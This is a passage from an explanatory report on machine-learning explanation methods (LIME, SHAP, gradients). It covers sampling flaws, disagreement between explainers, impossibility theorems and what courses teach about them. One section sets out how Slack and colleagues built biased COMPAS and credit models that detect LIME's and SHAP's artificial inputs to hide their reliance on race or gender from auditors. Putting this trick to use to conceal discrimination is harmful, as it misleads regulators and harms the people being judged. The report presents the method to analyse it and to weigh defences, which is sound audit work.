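These attributions describe the formulas correctly, since f depends on x₁ and not on x₂. But the difference between them comes entirely from inputs that don't exist, and such differences can be arbitrarily large. For example, the model h = 4x₁ − 3x₂ also predicts 0 and 1 for the two real cases. At (1, 1) its attributions are (2, −1.5), which add up to 0.5 as completeness requires. Someone reading them would conclude that x₂ counted heavily against this person, although nobody in the data has one feature without the other.

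This can happen without dishonesty. Training only on (0, 0) and (1, 1) could produce any of the three models, depending on details such as the starting weights.

### Hiding race from an auditor

A developer can also exploit the weakness, as Slack and colleagues showed in a November 2019 preprint and a February 2020 conference paper. In their scenario, a company wants to use a biased model for decisions about bail, parole or credit. Customers and regulators can query the model and run explanation methods on it, but they can't look inside. The researchers built models that used only race or gender to make predictions about real cases, but made innocuous predictions on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate.

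The researchers used three data sets. COMPAS contains the criminal histories and risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Communities and Crime describes American communities, and German Credit describes loan applicants. The researchers held out a tenth of each for testing and counted how often a harmless feature replaced race or gender as the top-ranked feature in the explanation.

| Data set | Cases | Biased rule uses | Lost first place in LIME | Lost first place in SHAP | Model made for SHAP agrees with biased rule |
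|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Racial composition | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the harmless feature's went from 0 to 0.42. The models made to fool LIME agreed with the openly biased rule on every held-out case, so they were just as discriminatory as that rule.

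The headline numbers make the evidence against SHAP look stronger than it is. On Communities and Crime, the model that fooled SHAP every time departed from the biased rule in a quarter of the real cases, so the explanation that made it look unbiased was partly accurate. When the researchers used two harmless features as decoys instead of one, race dropped from first place in only 67% of the COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities. They put this down to completeness, which tends to spread the attribution over several features when no single one explains the prediction. Race also keeps some of its score in their example SHAP explanation, so an auditor who reads past the top feature might still notice it.

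Changing the settings of LIME or SHAP doesn't stop a model from fooling them. Varying LIME's neighbourhood width, whose default Molnar couldn't explain, from 0.15 to 0.95 times the square root of the number of features made no difference. For SHAP, replacing the baseline of ten typical cases with five or fifteen didn't help, and a baseline of zeros made matters worse. Using a second explainer may help more, since the models made to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, though those made to fool SHAP also fooled LIME to varying degrees.

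The biased rules were also extreme enough to catch easily without an explanation method. The COMPAS rule classified every African American defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. An auditor with a few hundred real decisions could find that by counting the outcomes by race. Subtler biases are harder to identify this way, because outcomes may also differ between groups due to other features that vary with race. But the count uses only real cases, so a model's outputs on artificial ones can't affect it.

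### What realistic inputs would fix, and what they cost

The manipulation depends on the model distinguishing artificial inputs from real ones. When Slack and colleagues tried manipulated models that did this poorly, both LIME and SHAP again ranked race first. The obvious remedy is therefore to query the model only on inputs that could really occur.

For Shapley values, this means conditional sampling, which fills in the missing features only with values that occur with the fixed ones. In the two-feature example, fixing x₂ at 1 now forces x₁ to be 1. Whichever feature is fixed first raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25.

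| Model | Attributions at (1, 1), independent sampling | Attributions at (1, 1), conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| g = x₂ | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| h = 4x₁ − 3x₂ | (2, −1.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Behaviour on impossible inputs no longer affects the scores, so the strange ones for h disappear. But x₂ now gets half the credit for f, even though f never uses x₂.

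Conditional sampling can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, and how much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. For example, if a lender's model uses the length of an applicant's parental leave but not gender, conditional sampling would give gender some of the credit because the two are correlated. This would be useful to someone investigating indirect discrimination, but it would mislead a court deciding whether the lender used gender as an input. Independent sampling would give gender zero credit, which is correct about the model's inputs but could hide that parental leave acts as a proxy for gender.

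Faculty's *Getting explainability right*, a company blog post, uses the census columns mentioned above to argue for realistic inputs. In a model that predicts income, independent sampling "overstates the importance of marital status compared to relationship". It might even lead people to think that the model makes no use of relationship status, when the model picks up most of that information through marital status. This is right about the information, but a programmer would also be right to say that f doesn't use x₂ at all. Independent sampling shows which inputs the model's formula depends on, while realistic sampling shows which inputs help to predict its output.

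The difference matters in practice if the two features stop being equal and the input (0, 1) begins to occur. Then f predicts 0 and g predicts 1, and only the attributions from independent sampling could have revealed this disagreement in advance.

Conditional sampling also makes scores depend on how many similar columns the data contains. If the model uses one of n identical features, each feature gets a score of 0.5/n. With ten identical features, even the one the model uses scores only 0.05. Adding a redundant column to the data therefore changes the explanation even when the model stays the same.

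Realistic inputs are hard to generate. The LMU Munich slides on LIME's pitfalls offer two ways to get them. The first is to draw new points from the actual distribution of the data, which is particularly difficult when there are many features or when the features mix numbers and categories. The second is to fit LIME's simple model to training data instead of artificial points, which requires enough real cases near the one being explained. This is a problem for rare cases, which have few neighbours and may be the ones people most want explained.

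Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026) write in *Corr-SHAP* that most implementations of SHAP still assume independent features, which leads to "biased and unstable attributions" when features are correlated. They propose a sampler that takes the correlations into account, which should remove many impossible inputs. But correlation doesn't capture every kind of dependence. If x₁ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and x₂ = x₁², their correlation is zero, so a sampler that used only correlations would still produce the impossible input (0, 1).

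### Checking the inputs behind an explanation

Analysts who can't generate realistic inputs can at least check how unrealistic their inputs are. SLDS LMU's *Increasing Trust in Explanations*, undated slides from the same lecture course, teaches students to check whether LIME's artificial points and the mixed cases used to compute Shapley values are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on. One suggestion is to use a classifier that separates real cases from randomly generated ones.

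The other is DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that draws a neighbourhood of radius ε around every data point. A point with at least m data points in its neighbourhood is a core point and forms a cluster with them. A new input counts as realistic if it lies within a cluster, and as out of distribution otherwise.

In the two-feature example, the impossible input (0, 1) is at distance 1 from both kinds of real case. DBSCAN correctly rejects it with ε = 0.5, but accepts it with ε = 1 because it then falls inside a cluster. The slides acknowledge that the right ε and m aren't clear in advance, and that distances may become uninformative when there are many features.

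A failed check doesn't prove manipulation. LIME and SHAP generate the same sort of inputs whether or not the developer is honest, so many explanations of honest models would fail too. A failure means that the explanation rests partly on cases that don't occur. An auditor then has to find out whether that matters, for instance by comparing the explanation with one based on realistic inputs. Even a large difference between the two can arise without manipulation, as it does for the model f.

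The same slides offer a measure of robustness from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the researchers who found that LIME can explain near-identical points very differently. With e(x) for the vector of attributions at x, and d for distance, it is

ω(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / d(x, x′) among the neighbours x′ of x.

(The slides print "argmax" here, which would return the neighbour instead of the ratio.) A value near zero means that similar cases get similar explanations. This measure is useful for finding unstable explanations, but it can't reveal a hidden bias. If LIME gives every defendant a coefficient of 0.42 on the same harmless feature and 0 on race, the explanation gets a perfect score of zero even though it is false, because it doesn't differ between defendants.

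*SHLIME* (2025) repeats Slack and colleagues' COMPAS experiment and tests ways to make LIME and SHAP more robust. Such experiments are a reasonable start, but a defence that works against the 2019 manipulation may fail against a developer who knows about the defence.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) doubt that better explainers can solve the problem when the people giving and receiving an explanation have conflicting interests. They argue that post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous in realistic applications to achieve the transparency that legal rules aim for, and that other mechanisms often serve those aims better. The two-feature example supports their argument. Even without manipulation, whoever chooses the sampling scheme decides whether x₂ gets none of the credit or half of it. There are good arguments for both choices, so a lender that produces its own explanations can choose the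 more flattering one.

### Misuse or defect?

A teacher can present the way LIME and SHAP are misled as something dishonest developers do or as a fault in the methods. Honest analysts who hear only about dishonest developers have no reason to worry about their own explanations, even though these can mislead without any dishonesty. If auditors hear only about a sampling fault, they may not expect anyone to exploit it. Researchers noticed the fault first. Slack and colleagues cite earlier work by Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, who had noted that the artificial points in LIME and SHAP make little intuitive sense, especially for structured data.

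The story of misuse is the easier one to retell. *Bias Goes Undercover*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a "malicious system" and suggests that bad publicity would deter a major AI provider from using one. It adds that more realistic sampling would defeat the trick, but it wrongly states that SHAP was harder to fool when the system was "biased on two features". The biased rule used one feature throughout, while the number of decoys rose to two. Molnar's warning in his SHAP chapter also concerns intentionally misleading explanations.

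On their own, LMU Munich's slides on LIME's pitfalls count as a caveat. They cover both the flaw in LIME's sampling and the deliberate manipulation of LIME, but as separate problems. Near the beginning, the lecturers describe sampling that ignores correlations as a defect and give the two remedies. Seven slides later, they turn to the developer who hides a bias. They file the first problem under "sampling procedure" and the second under "surrogate model", the simple model that LIME fits. This is a little misleading, since the manipulation works through the sampling. They do note that LIME can sample out-of-distribution points, but they don't return to the remedies, which would also help here.

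The unit on trust changes the grade for the SLDS LMU course. It starts from the defect that models are unreliable where they have little data, which also makes explanations that depend on those regions unreliable. It then presents the manipulation as a test for explanation methods, an "important way to diagnose an explanation approach". It also teaches the clustering check in enough detail for students to run it on the inputs behind a LIME or SHAP explanation. The result is therefore a taught test in the LMU lectures. The unit emphasizes the defect and uses the dishonest developer to demonstrate it.

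Biecek and Burzykowski's *Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021) introduces explanation methods step by step, with examples in R and Python. Its chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* lists two drawbacks of Shapley values. They can mislead when the model isn't additive, and they take a long time to compute for large models. The chapter's reference list includes software from 2020, so Biecek and Burzykowski were still working on it after the preprint came out. Its grade is "absent" because it mentions neither the manipulation nor the problem of unrealistic inputs.

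The omission is noticeable because the problem arises in the chapter's own example. The chapter explains a model's prediction for Johnny D, an eight-year-old boy travelling first class on the Titanic with a fare of 72. The contributions of fare and class change sign depending on the order in which they enter the calculation, and the authors sensibly advise caution because the two features interact in the model. But fare and class are also correlated in the data. Fixing the fare at 72 and drawing the class from other passengers creates some third-class boys with expensive tickets, and the model may never have learned anything about such passengers.

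The grade doesn't cover all of *Explanatory Model Analysis*, because a later section, "Correlated explanatory variables", can't be graded from its heading alone. A reading group's notes on the book's LIME chapter, R4DS's *Code Examples in R*, suggest that correlations between age, gender and class may partly explain why different LIME packages give different explanations for Johnny D. The notes treat the effect of correlation as a property of the methods, with no dishonest party involved.

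Kush Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which shares its title with the Tübingen book, came out in 2022 according to the author's CV, Varshney (2026). The outline of a draft chapter, Manning's *Interpretability and explainability*, doesn't show whether the chapter covers the manipulation, so it gets no grade. The outline sorts explanation methods by audience. It lists LIME, SHAP and saliency maps under explanations for decision makers, such as staff who use a model's predictions in their work. The methods it lists for regulators are mostly models that can be inspected directly, including decision trees, rule sets and logistic regression. The developer in Slack and colleagues' scenario wants to deceive regulators, who could read the rule itself in a small decision tree instead of inferring it from artificial inputs.

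## What are students told to do when explainers disagree?

Two explanation methods can rank the same features in opposite orders without either being wrong. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant three points for the first year in a job, nothing for later years, and one point for every thousand dollars of savings. With x₁ for years in the job and x₂ for thousands saved, the score is

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·min(x₁, 1) + x₂.

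An applicant at (2, 1), with two years in the job and a thousand dollars saved, scores 4. The gradient there is (0, 1), because time in the job stops adding points after the first year. The Shapley values against a baseline of (0, 0) are (3, 1), because the job adds 3 points and the savings add 1, whichever is added first. Savings therefore rank first by gradient, while time in the job ranks first by Shapley value.

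An applicant who wants a higher score needs the gradient, which shows that more savings will help and another year in the job won't. An auditor who wants to know where the four points came from needs the Shapley values, and either person would be misled by the other's explanation.

The conflict is easy to understand here because the formula is visible. With a real model, the analyst has only two contradictory bar charts. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens and what people do about it. The figures below come from the 2024 journal version.

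### What practitioners count as disagreement

The researchers first held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. All of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited through mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so the interviewees were keen users and the figures may not hold for data scientists in general.

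Most of the 25 interviewees looked at the top five to ten features, and 21 called these the most critical information in an explanation. Nineteen cared about the sign of a score, 18 about the order of the top features, and 16 about the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. As an example of conflicting signs, one interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. But 24 said that the scores weren't comparable, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values mean different things.

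Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, none of which uses the size of the scores except to rank features. Let T(E, k) be the k features with the largest absolute scores in explanation E. Feature agreement between explanations A and B is

|T(A, k) ∩ T(B, k)| / k.

Three stricter measures count a shared feature only if its rank, its sign or both also match. The remaining two apply to any set of features the user selects. The last column of the table compares the gradient with the Shapley values in the lending example, using both features.

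| Measure | Definition | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that the explanations have in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of the selected features | −1 |
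| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of selected features that come in the same order | 0 |

Feature agreement is perfect here only because k = 2 covers every feature, and it drops to 0 with k = 1. Sign agreement is 0.5 because the gradient gives the job a score of zero, while its Shapley value is positive. Two correct explanations can therefore get nearly any agreement score, depending on the measure.

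### How much do explainers disagree?

The experiments compared LIME, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by weighted regression. For tabular data, the researchers used COMPAS, with 4,937 defendants and seven features, and German Credit, with 1,000 applicants and twenty features. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each dataset. Tree models have no gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain them.

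The researchers explained the predictions of an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence, on 7,600 news sentences, and those of ResNet-18, an image network, on 1,449 photographs. They raised the number of random samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise shouldn't account for most of the disagreement.

On the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly on both tabular data sets, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients. Disagreement was worse on the news sentences, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On those sentences, LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

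Explainers showed both their strongest and weakest agreement on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features, but both scored the same predefined segments of each picture. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues conclude that disagreement could depend heavily on how finely the image is divided.

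These numbers need to be compared with chance. Two random rankings of COMPAS's seven features would share about 3.6 of their top five on average, a feature agreement of 0.71. The researchers call disagreement non-trivial when agreement is below 0.75, a threshold barely above chance on this measure. Rank agreement is much stricter. Random rankings would score 0.14 for seven features and 0.02 for a 44-word sentence, about the average length in the news data. A rank agreement just below 0.1 on the news sentences is poor, but still several times what chance would give.

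*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites this study as finding a median rank correlation below 0.5 across its methods and tasks. The journal version of the study doesn't report that median. It uses 0.5 as the threshold for a non-trivial disagreement in rank correlation.

### How practitioners choose

In a separate online study, 25 people each compared five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. Thirteen were academics, and twelve had also taken part in the interviews. The researchers picked cases where the explanations disagreed strongly. (Their appendix says they picked the highest rank correlation, which would have selected for agreement and is presumably a slip.) Participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of responses. This confirms that the measures capture something people notice, but it doesn't show how common disagreement is, because the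 cases were chosen for it.

When participants had to say which explanation they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. The most common reasons were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published (33%). Others chose the explanation that matched their intuition (32%), or said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data (23%).

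None of these reasons is much evidence about the model. Intuition is particularly risky, because an analyst looking for a fault needs an explanation that can differ from what they expect. One participant gave a better answer, that the choice depends on whether one wants a comparison with a baseline individual or the model's immediate local behaviour, which is exactly how the auditor and the applicant differ.

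Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used rules of thumb, such as preferring well-documented software, five had no clear way to resolve the conflicts, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of participants used ad hoc heuristics or were uncertain, but that figure is 12 of these 14 people, not of all 25 participants.

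### Wrong explanations or different questions?

Krishna and colleagues worry that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations, which implies that when two explanations disagree, at least one is wrong. They suggest that a complex model makes the true explanation harder to find, so different methods are more likely to produce different false ones. In support, they found that disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression.

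But one would also expect that pattern if the methods measure different things. A logistic regression weighs its inputs in the same proportions at every point, so it matters little whether a method measures the effect of a small change or a large one. In a neural network the proportions can vary from point to point, so small and large changes can give different results.

Tessa Han and Himabindu Lakkaraju, who both worked on the disagreement study, developed this second reading with Suraj Srinivas in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). As Krishna and colleagues summarise it, the standard explainers all approximate the model near an input with a linear function, but they use different neighbourhoods and measures of error.

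In the lending example, three methods give different coefficients, and each correctly summarises the same function over different inputs. In a tiny neighbourhood of (2, 1), the best linear approximation has coefficients (0, 1), which is the gradient. Switching each feature only between its actual value and zero gives (3, 1), the Shapley values. A LIME-style regression on points spread evenly from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 4 gives the job a coefficient of about 0.47, because it averages over the steep and flat parts of the function.

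Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju advise deciding which inputs the explanation should cover, then using the method that approximates the model most faithfully on those inputs. No method can be the most faithful everywhere, which *Position* (2026) describes as a no-free-lunch theorem. Their advice is better than picking a favourite method, but practitioners must still choose a neighbourhood, which is no easier than it was with LIME's unexplained default width.

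Some experiments fit this account without proving it. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training language models to give explanations that match the attributions for their answers. The improvement mostly disappeared when the explanations were scored with a different attribution method, and LIME and integrated gradients agreed on the best explanation only about 20% of the time. The study concludes that each method captures a distinct notion of importance. But the improvement would also disappear if one of the methods were unreliable.

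Some disagreement does come from unreliable explainers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tested how grouping numerical values into bins changes the attributions for age, and compared each change with the variation from running the same explainer again. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP. In four of six conditions, LIME's raw score for age changed no more than it did between repeated runs. An analyst should therefore run LIME at least twice before concluding that it disagrees with SHAP. Both runs answer the same question, so any difference between them must come from LIME's own variation.

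*Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes the second reading further and says that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This claim goes too far when someone has said what they want to know. If the applicant at (2, 1) asks how to gain points, "stay in your job" is a wrong answer, whatever axioms it satisfies.

### Can explainers be made to agree?

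In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Additive Explanations of Machine Learning Models through Increased Alignment*, Laberge (2024) tries to reduce disagreement between explanation methods instead of ranking them. He argues that attempts to rank them haven't worked so far because the best explanation depends on the quality metric. He puts the methods into one mathematical framework and proves that when they all agree, they match the explanation of an additive model, in which each feature has a separate effect. He therefore proposes using agreement to get the reference answer that explanations otherwise lack.

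Laberge addresses three sources of disagreement: interactions between features, using only a sample of the data, and having several models that fit the data about equally well. To handle interactions, his software can group features or use a tree to divide the data into regions where features interact less. *GRANITE* (2026) also divides the feature space, choosing regions that minimise the influence of either interactions or feature distribution.

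Such a division makes the methods agree on the earlier example, f = x₁x₂, where the gradient is (1, 1) but the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). Suppose x₂ can only be 0 or 1, and each value defines a region. Where x₂ = 1, the model is f = x₁, so with a baseline of (0, 1) both methods give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. But x₂ has lost its Shapley value of 0.5, because the choice of region now accounts for its effect. The explanation is fine as long as it states the region as well as the scores.

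Removing interactions can't reconcile every pair of methods either. The lending model has no interactions, but its gradient and Shapley values disagree because the effect of the job isn't linear.

A simpler idea is to average the explanations. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, compared the overall feature rankings from SHAP and LIME. The two rankings shared eight of their top ten features but ordered those eight differently, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.43 that wasn't statistically significant. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. The study concludes that an average of two such rankings "is not the consensus of anything". In the lending example, the average would be (1.5, 1), which is neither what the applicant could gain nor what the auditor wants to account for.

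### Does it help to compare several methods?

Advice to compare methods is usually based on the assumption that agreement makes an explanation more trustworthy. This is reasonable in science generally, where a result is less likely to be an artefact if different kinds of measurement produce it. Whether the assumption holds for attributions depends on how different the methods are.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested whether the method that disagrees most with the others is more likely to be wrong. They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so neither the position nor the type of a token should have mattered. For each of six methods, they recorded where the highest-scoring token fell and measured how far this distribution was from uniform and from the other methods' distributions. The method that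 differed most from the others was also the most biased, both on the artificial data and on a natural-language task.

That is some support for distrusting outliers. But Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their overall bias score combines the method's bias with the model's own. If a model really favoured the first position, a method that showed this would look biased. The majority also may not be right on other tasks.

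*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) argues against evaluating a new explanation method by how well it agrees with established ones, because no existing method has been shown to be good enough to serve as the standard. It also reports low agreement among all the methods tested on a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. A new method could therefore fail such a test simply because the established methods disagree with each other.

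Methods that share an assumption can also agree on a wrong answer. For the earlier model h = 4x₁ − 3x₂, whose two features are always equal in the data, LIME's coefficients are (4, −3) and the Shapley values from independent sampling are (2, −1.5). The features have the same order and signs in both explanations, so all six measures give a perfect score. But both methods give x₂ a negative value only because they use inputs where the two features differ, which never occur in the data.

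A second method is less useful as a check when it shares assumptions with the first. If two methods each get the top feature wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4%. If the errors always come from the same artificial inputs, both are wrong in 20%, and the second method raises confidence without catching any errors.

Some methods agree because they compute nearly the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several equivalences, including one between a form of layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input on ReLU networks without bias terms. The pairs that agreed best in the COMPAS experiments were also closely related. SmoothGrad averages gradients, and gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply by the input.

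An auditor who finds that LIME and SHAP agree about one model also learns little about another, even if the two models have always made the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) concerns models of different types that get different attributions despite making the same predictions.

Comparing methods is most useful when they disagree. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. In the lending example, two queries explain the whole conflict. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 leaves the model's score at 4, while lowering it to 0 drops the score to 1. With hundreds of interacting features the search is much harder, but the analyst can still ask which input change each attribution score describes and try that change on the model.

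### What three courses teach

Masís compares SHAP with LIME in his book, and Molnar includes a comparison box in his. The three courses below all cover several attribution methods, so they also have to give students some way to choose among them.

LMU Munich's *Pitfalls and Best Practices* gives the soundest general rule, that the goal should guide the choice of method. The lecturers ask whether students want to understand the model or the process that generated the data. The answer helps them choose between independent and realistic sampling, but it can't settle which method the applicant or the auditor needs, because both want to understand the model and they need different methods. The slides also recommend checking for dependent features and quantifying uncertainty, which would help students recognise noise like that in LIME.

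The lecturers come closest to discussing disagreement in an example with two linear models, lasso and ridge regression, trained on data in which two features have a correlation of 0.98. Lasso shrinks one of the two coefficients to zero, while ridge can give both features similar coefficients. Here the models differ, and the slides don't mention that two explainers can disagree about the same model. The slides are undated and follow a 2021 paper, so the lecturers may have written them before the disagreement study came out. But the course was still current in 2025, and its treatment of the disagreement problem in this unit is graded "absent".

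University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 18* (2024) tells students to avoid the problem by building an interpretable model whenever one is accurate enough. For other cases, students learn LIME, then SHAP in *Lecture 19* (2024) and gradient methods in *Lecture 20* (2024). The lecturer presents SmoothGrad and gradient times input as improvements on the plain gradient. Students could easily conclude that the newer method is right when two maps differ, which is one of the rules of thumb Krishna's participants used.

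In *CIS 7000 Lecture 20 Part 2*, a guest segment of the same session, Xue comes closer to addressing the problem. He describes a "fundamental dilemma", listing the large number of attribution methods as both an advantage and a drawback, and asks what "important" means. He proposes measuring the quality of explanations, for example by removing the top features and seeing how far the score falls. Tomsett and colleagues found that changing the details of such tests can reverse how they rank methods, so this may only move the disagreement from the explanations to the metrics.

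Xue also teaches a guarantee called stability, which applies when an attribution selects some features. An explanation is stable if the selected features produce the prediction and adding others doesn't change it. Checking every addition is impractical, so he averages the model's output over many copies of the input, in which each feature is kept with probability λ. If the most likely class leads the second most likely by at least 2λr when only the selected features are visible, adding up to r more can't change the prediction. With λ = 1/8 and a lead of 0.5, the guarantee covers two extra features.

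Stability is useful, but it isn't enough to choose between two conflicting explanations. For f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), selecting only x₁ gives the output 1, and so does selecting only x₂. Both selections are stable, yet they share no features. The Penn lectures never mention that explainers give conflicting results for the same prediction, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 21* (2024) moves on to other kinds of explanation. The grade is again "absent", although adding one sentence to Xue's dilemma would have changed it.

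Silva gives the most direct advice, in slides from October 2025 at New York University. Silva recommends LIME for simple explanations with few features, and SHAP for complete attributions with a theoretical foundation. A comparison table gives LIME four stars out of five for interpretability and SHAP three, and summarises their uses as "quick local explanations" and "rigorous feature attribution". This is sensible advice for choosing software, but it doesn't help a student who has run both and got different top features, except by suggesting that SHAP wins because it is more rigorous. The Shapley axioms don't determine whether the applicant's question or the auditor's is the right one.

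Silva includes a slide on the lack of consensus about what feature importance should mean, and tells students that the choice between independent and conditional sampling depends on their goals. But the code examples apply LIME to Californian house prices and SHAP to white wine quality, so students never see both methods explain the same prediction. The disagreement problem is absent here too, more than three years after the preprint.

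The wine example also contains a small disagreement between the SHAP package and the formula used to check it. For a linear model, each SHAP value should equal the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline mean. Silva's code checks this for one wine, and all eleven features fail. For fixed acidity, the formula gives about −0.040 and the package −0.035. The printed numbers imply that the package used a mean acidity of about 6.76, while the check used the training set's mean of 6.87, probably because the package took its baseline from a sample of the training data. The slides mark the eleven failures with crosses but don't comment on them, although verifying the match is a stated learning objective.

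## What do the impossibility theorems rule out, and have they reached textbooks?

An exact Shapley value may give no information about what would happen if the feature changed. In the lending example, time in the job had a Shapley value of 3, although another year in the job would have added no points. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. With SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods, a single attribution can't reliably show how a flexible model responds to nearby changes in a feature. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in PNAS in 2024.

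Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, which the trials used to compare patients' survival. If that inference fails, someone could drop a rule that does affect the hazard ratio.

### The theorem

When feature j of an input x moves by up to δ in either direction and the other features stay fixed, the output of a model f may rise, fall or stay the same. An applicant who wants a higher score needs to know the direction of the change, while an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray needs to know whether the output changes at all.

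The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Those functions can be curved, so a linear method isn't limited to linear models. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP with independent sampling. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

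There are also two assumptions.

1. The baseline includes some values of the feature outside the range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. If the baseline is the training data, one such case is enough.
2. The possible models include ones that show either behaviour within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks qualify, because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

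Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "rises", taken for whichever rising model gives the user the most trouble. Sensitivity is the same thing for "falls" and the falling models. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both measures, and one who always answers "falls" scores 0 on one and 1 on the other. Both users reach the bound without the attribution, so no way of reading it can guarantee a better result.

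### Three models with the same attribution

The proof constructs models that behave differently near x but get the same attribution. A one-feature example shows how. Let x = 1, δ = 0.5, and the baseline be the single value 0. By completeness, the attribution must be f(1) − f(0). Each model below connects the listed points with straight lines.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | f(1.5) | Attribution at x = 1 |
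|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near x | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling near x | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three models predict 1 and have an attribution of 0, so a user has to treat them alike. If the user answers "falls" with probability t on seeing a 0, the answer is right for the falling model with probability t and for the rising model with probability 1 − t. Sensitivity is therefore at most t and specificity at most 1 − t, which gives the bound.

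The same construction can produce any other attribution. In the rising model, lowering f(0) from 1 to −4 and redrawing the line to f(0.5) changes the attribution from 0 to 5 but leaves the model unchanged between 0.5 and 1.5. With several features, the model is a sum of such functions, one per feature, and linearity ensures that each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

The problem arises because completeness ties the attribution to the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from any change the user is considering. Bilodeau and colleagues contrast their result with one by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, also from 2022, who proved that continuous attribution methods can fail to show which way to move the input near a model's decision boundary. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem holds at any input, not only near a boundary.

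### A wrong sign from a simple formula

The three models in the table may look contrived, but an ordinary formula can mislead in the same way. Let f(x) = x² − x, with baseline values of −1, 0 and 1 equally likely. The model's outputs for them are 2, 0 and 0, which average 2/3. At x = 1 the prediction is 0, so the attribution is

0 − 2/3 = −2/3.

The slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1, so raising x to 1.1 increases the output to 0.11, and lowering it to 0.9 reduces the output to −0.09. A user might wrongly conclude that x should go down.

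Bilodeau and colleagues also worked out how often this happens in a family of such formulas, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time but less than half. For n = 2 and the baseline above, it is wrong whenever a lies between 0.5 and 3, which has a probability of about 31%. (Their proof also needs the baseline to average zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result. With a constant baseline of about 0.95, the sign is almost never wrong.)

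The sign of the attribution is better than chance in this family, but it is still a poor guide to action because nothing in the attribution distinguishes the 31% from the rest.

### How do attributions do on trained networks?

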